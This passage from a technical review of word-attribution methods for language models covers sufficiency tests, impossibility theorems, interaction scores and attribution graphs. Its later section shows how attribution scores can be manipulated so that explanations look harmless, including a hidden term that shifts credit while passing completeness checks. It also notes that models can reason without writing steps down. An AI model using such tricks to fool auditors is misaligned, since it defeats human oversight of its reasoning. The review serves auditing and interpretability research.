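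| Method | Average number of words kept | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but they kept about four times as many words. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, also benefited from keeping more words.

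Their correction raises every score to a power $a$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,a} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores three words 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first keeps 1.2 words on average and the second keeps 2.4. If the target is to keep 40% of the words on average, the first set of scores needs no change. Raising each score in the second set to a power of about 4.45 gives 0.63, 0.37 and 0.20, so both methods now keep 1.2 words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve.

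With this correction, random scores did worse than integrated gradients on sufficiency. Across five datasets, integrated gradients scored 0.504 on Llama, compared with 0.427 for random scores, and 0.458 on Mistral, compared with 0.365. DeepLIFT and gradient times input were within 0.01 of integrated gradients on both models, so integration again made little difference.

The results for Soft-NC are less encouraging. On Llama, integrated gradients got 0.864 and random scores got 0.779, but on Mistral both got 0.499. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on each model, with 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral. Its lead on Llama depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where all the values are far higher than elsewhere. Without that dataset, its Llama average is 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for raw attention weights.

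Fixing the number of words makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the inputs are still unnatural, because a text with zeros in place of some embeddings is unlike anything in training. They also found that the methods did better than random scores only when the target was above about 0.5. They can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, a list of active terms usually contains far fewer than half of the words in a prompt, and in that range the methods did no better than chance in these tests.

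## What a word score cannot explain

Even when a score correctly predicts the effect of removing a word, it may not show how the output would respond to a different change or what information the model used from the word.

### How the output responds to other changes

Take two models with one input each:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so by completeness the input scores 1 in each. If $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 but $g$ falls to 0.88, because $g$ peaks at $x = 0.75$. A positive score therefore doesn't show that increasing the input further would raise the output. It does give the effect of removing the input, since setting $x$ back to 0 lowers both outputs by 1.

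Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties. The first is completeness, relative to a baseline that can be a single input or, as in expected gradients, a distribution of inputs. The second is a form of linearity, which requires that if a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, $\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of input $j$ equals the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

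The theorem also assumes two things about the setting:

- Input $j$ can vary continuously around its actual value $x_j$, and the baseline has some probability of falling outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, which runs from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any model that follows a chosen pattern inside that neighbourhood and continues outside it in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition when the chosen pattern is itself piecewise linear.

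Suppose a user wants to tell from the scores whether the output rises or falls with $x_j$ in the neighbourhood. Call the rule's lowest success rate over all rising models its specificity, and its lowest success rate over all falling models its sensitivity. For any rule that uses only the scores, and any two patterns the user wants to tell apart,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

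A coin toss tells rising models from falling ones equally well. A rule that is right at least 90% of the time for every falling model is right at most 10% of the time for some rising models.

The proof works by showing that any score can occur with any local pattern. Let the output $F(x)$ be $2 - x$ near $x = 1$, so that it falls as $x$ rises. With a baseline of 0, the score is $F(1) - F(0) = 1 - F(0)$. If $F(0)$ is −4, the score is 5, and if $F(0)$ is 6, the score is −5. A straight line from either starting value can join the falling part at $x = 0.9$. The two models behave identically near the real input but get opposite scores because their outputs differ far from it.

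This is a worst-case result over a class of models, so it doesn't prove that the scores for one trained network are useless. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether each scoring method could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images. None of the datasets contained text.

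They also give a result about averages, for models of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time, provided that the baseline's average value of $x^n$ is between 0.5 and 1. When the signs differ, the score gives the wrong direction for the effect of a small change in $x$. The result also requires a baseline with a mean of zero, a condition the proposition omits. How often the signs differ can depend heavily on the baseline. When $n = 2$, they differ about 31% of the time with a baseline that is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, but only about 2% of the time with a baseline fixed at 0.8.

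Attribution still has several uses. Most of these methods recover a linear model exactly, and a plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Completeness also still holds under the theorems. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can take many runs. In their example of ten inputs and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity to small changes over 90% of the time.

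A word can't be increased by 10% as a number can, so slopes matter less for prompts than for numerical data. The equivalent problem for text is that a score measured against zero embeddings doesn't show what the model would do if "Germany" replaced "France". Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for continuous inputs but expect it to hold for discrete ones with more than a few possible values. At the embeddings, layer conductance equals integrated gradients, so the theorem applies directly. In deeper layers, the example of $f$ and $g$ also works if $x$ is a hidden unit.

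An explanation can tell a user more if the user already knows something about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other inputs. Suppose a user learns that the output is 1 at $x = 1$ and that the slope there is −1. If the model could be any differentiable function, its output at 1.5 could still be anything. But if the slope can't change by more than 1 per unit of $x$, the output at 1.5 must lie between 0.375 and 0.625. The paper proves results of this kind for tabular data and several types of explanation. Its proofs that explanations can be uninformative also hold for any finite number of explanations, so scoring more prompts doesn't solve the problem by itself. A useful limit on how sharply a large language model can change its output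 would be hard to establish.

### Words that work together

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the result of Bilodeau and colleagues as unsurprising, since simple scores can hardly capture a highly nonlinear model. But it also proves that scores for single inputs fail even on some extremely simple functions, and it proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

Individual word scores don't show whether a group of words contributes independently or only in combination. Let $F = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Each input scores 0.5, as in the earlier example with hidden units, but removing either one reduces the output to 0. With $F = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, each input again scores 0.5, but removing one only halves the output.

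Negation is the obvious case in language. Let $p$ be 1 if "good" is present and $q$ be 1 if "not" is present, and let the sentiment be

$$F = p - 2pq$$

Suppose a model outputs +1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good". For "not good", integrated gradients from an empty text gives "good" a score of 0 and "not" a score of −1. A list of words with nonzero scores would therefore omit "good", even though "not" changes the output only when "good" is present.

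Interaction scores add a number for each pair of words. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to its own scores, which shows how much of one input's score depends on another input. For two different inputs, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

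They call this method Integrated Hessians. An input's own effect is whatever remains of its score after subtracting its interactions.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, take a different approach. Two of them also devised conductance, and they acknowledge that attributions don't reveal a network's logic. Their index sets a word's own effect to the change when it is added to an empty text. For a text of two words, the pair gets the output with both words, minus the outputs with each word alone, plus the output with neither. In longer texts, they average this over the possible orders of adding words. The results for "not good" are:

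| Method | "good" | "not" | The pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | −1 | | −1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The Shapley–Taylor row is the easiest to read. In it, "good" is positive, "not" has no effect alone, and the two together reverse the sentiment. The effects separate this way because one of the index's axioms assigns a pure interaction entirely to the pair. Integrated Hessians assigns half of the product to the two words' own effects.

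In trained models, interactions can show whether a model handles negation. Janizek and colleagues gave "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment models. DistilBERT rated it positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad".

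Methods can disagree about interactions as much as they do about single words. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several methods on a review whose writer was "completely blown away" by a film. The Shapley–Taylor list begins with the pair "blown" and "away", while the list from the paper's own method begins with the single word "remember". The top two pairs from Integrated Hessians both include punctuation.

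The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 190 for 20 words to 499,500 for 1,000 words, and there are far more groups of three or more words. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), one earlier framework for interaction scores doesn't scale past about 20 inputs. A newer method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

### What the model took from a word

Even a complete table of interactions wouldn't show what information the model used. A high score for "France" could reflect the country, its language or its location in Europe. Medical researchers face the same ambiguity when models read heart traces. *Signal or noise?* points out that when a heatmap highlights the T-wave, one part of the trace, the model might be using the wave's height, its shape or the length of an interval that ends there.

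Attribution graphs are meant to fill this gap by scoring the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using units called features. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The method then treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisors as constants, as RelP does. With those fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words and an error term. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. Removing the weakest parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which still account for four fifths of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

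One prompt gives the name of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym, N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG". Even if a ranked list of words had put the same three at the top, it couldn't have shown that the model was using their initials.

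The graph describes the substitute network, though, which isn't a perfect copy of the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest substitute, the top next token matched the original's for only half of a set of test prompts. For a single prompt, they add error terms that make the outputs match exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that the two models work the same way. Changing features in the original model mostly had the effects that the graphs predicted, with some exceptions. As in *DePass*, the attention weights are fixed, so a graph gives a word no credit for directing attention. The researchers suspect that this is why "National" barely appears in the acronym graph.

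Other researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons, which avoids the need for a substitute. In their neuron study, Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons can describe a computation about as compactly as learned features can. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of "neuron poles" in a Qwen model have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

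Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the model's expert neurons raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

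In a LessWrong reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questions how far the sparsity result extends. The reply reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read that many neuron descriptions for every token, however clear they were. Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer neurons, as the grammar circuits of about 200 neurons suggest.

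In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic Fellows project, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translate these vectors into words using the J-lens, which averages gradients over many texts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, though most of them had some connection to the fact.

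Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the J-lens's average, and they offer a corrected version. Usefulness has to be tested separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

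A vector's meaning may depend on the strength at which it is added. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that pushes a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt optimised the vector to do this, so ordinary neurons may behave more simply. Still, the experiment is a good reason to check a neuron's label at several strengths.

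Conductance could help researchers choose which neurons to examine in this work. If they kept the scores for individual MLP neurons instead of adding them up at each position, they could look up or write descriptions of the highest-scoring neurons.

### Whole answers and chains of reasoning

A score for a single next token explains very little of a long answer. Adding up the scores for all the answer's tokens explains the probability of that exact wording, but users usually care about the content, which the model could have expressed in many other ways.

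*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX, a method that scores words by their effect on the meaning of the whole response. ConceptX picks out the content words in a prompt, keeps random subsets of them, and replaces the others with neutral words or antonyms. The model answers each altered prompt. A second model turns the answers into vectors, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar the answers are. If the average similarity to the original answer is 0.9 when the prompt contains "nurse" and 0.6 when it doesn't, "nurse" scores 0.3. ConceptX can also compare the answers with a chosen quality, such as positive sentiment, instead of the original answer.

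On three models, ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP, a similar method that deletes tokens. Editing the words it ranked highest shifted the sentiment of answers by 0.252, compared with 0.131 for random edits. Editing top-ranked words in prompts designed to get harmful answers cut their success rate from 46.3% to 24.2%, although some methods based on prompting did better. The main accuracy test measures similarity between answers the same way the scores do, which probably favours ConceptX. It also used prompts of under 60 tokens and answers of at most 100, so it is weak evidence about long responses. Two answers can also be similar overall but differ in one crucial detail, such as a drug dose.

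Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the exact response $r$ but treat it as a single unit. The score of the prompt token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid \text{prompt})}{\Pr(r \mid \text{prompt with token } \mu \text{ unknown})}$$

The denominator averages the output's probability over every token that could fill the gap, weighting each token by how likely the model considers it given the rest of the prompt. Suppose "France", "Italy" and "Spain" are equally likely in "The capital of ... is", and the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 with "France" and 0 with the others. The average is 0.3, so "France" scores $\log(0.9/0.3) = \log 3$, or about 1.1.

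This score needs no baseline or path, but it can't exceed the negative logarithm of the token's probability of filling the gap. If the rest of the prompt makes "France" 90% likely, its score can be at most 0.105, even if the answer depends entirely on that word. The score therefore measures how much a word adds to what the rest of the prompt implies. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on eight models and seven prompts, and they explicitly don't claim to describe how a model reaches its decisions.

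Neither method explains a chain of reasoning. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 3 + 4, and the model writes "51" and then "55". Most of the score for "55" may go to the "51" the model has just written, and tracing "51" back to the "17" and "3" in the prompt takes a separate calculation. Models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so even perfect scores for the written steps could miss part of the process.

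### Convincing scores and correct ones

A list of words can look right to a reader without matching what the model did. Shilpika and colleagues describe research that distinguishes plausible explanations, which agree with the reasons people would give, from faithful ones, which match what the model did. The radiologist who rated the top words for brain-scan requests was judging plausibility.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that attribution can produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights. The paper compares this problem to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found apparent responses to the people's emotions because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many places in the brain at once. A useful control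 is to run the same attribution analysis on an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy's list of active terms looks just as sensible, the original list is not evidence of what the model learned in training.

People can also misread a faithful score as a fact about the world. Suppose a model estimates $z$ from two inputs, $x_1 = z + s$ and $x_2 = s$, where $s$ is unrelated to $z$. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, and with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $x_2$ a score of $-s$. That score is faithful because the model does subtract $x_2$, but $x_2$ alone contains no information about $z$. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods that give importance to such variables. Similarly, a word that scores highly in a model of medical notes may have no link to the disease.

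A model's owner can make the scores misleading on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a language model with a second network that dominated the gradients but did not affect the predictions. They could train the second network to concentrate its gradients on common words such as "the". Maps of important words then highlighted irrelevant words in text classification, question answering and a test of logical inference between sentences.

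Integrating along a path doesn't remove this weakness. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the original model be $F = x_1$. With both words present, their scores are 1 and 0. Now add a hidden term:

$$F = x_1 + 30\,x_1(1 - x_1)\,x_2$$

The extra term is zero whenever $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so it doesn't change the output for any possible text. Along the path, however, it moves 5 points from the first word to the second, and the scores become −4 and 5. They still add up to 1, so the completeness check passes. Deleting each word separately would reveal the discrepancy, because only deleting the first word changes the output.

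Later research on other kinds of data supports this. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which people designed models to produce harmless-looking explanations, and another that found such explanations hard to audit afterwards. There is no need to suspect sabotage in a well-known open model, but a company's own word scores are poor evidence that its model ignores, say, an applicant's gender. An auditor would do better to change the gender in the application and compare the results.

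### Scores as a source of hypotheses

The best argument for word scores is that they are an easy way to decide what to test. Günther and colleagues consider their negative results less of a problem for exploration and debugging, where a wrong lead wastes some time but does little other harm.

For the France prompt, high scores for "capital" and "France" suggest that the first word supplies the relation and the second the country. If so, "The capital of Italy is" should give "Rome", and "The currency of France is" should give "the euro". Changing both words, as in "The currency of Japan is", tests whether the model combines them correctly. If the model still answered "Paris" after "capital" became "currency", its answer wouldn't depend on the relation, however high "capital" had scored. These edits also produce ordinary sentences, which avoids a problem with many removal tests, where removing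 words damages the input.

Scores save runs on long prompts by narrowing down which words to test. In a five-word prompt, removing every word and every pair takes only 15 runs, fewer than the 50 steps of a typical conductance calculation. In a 1,000-word prompt, the same test would take 500,500 runs, while testing a shortlist of 20 words and their pairs takes 210. The shortlist should come from scores assigned to the input words rather than to positions in a deep layer.

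The analyst should also test 20 words chosen at random from similar places in the prompt, because short lists did no better than chance in some of the removal tests. If changing the random words affects the answer just as much, the scores haven't helped, and it makes more sense to choose edits by reading the prompt.
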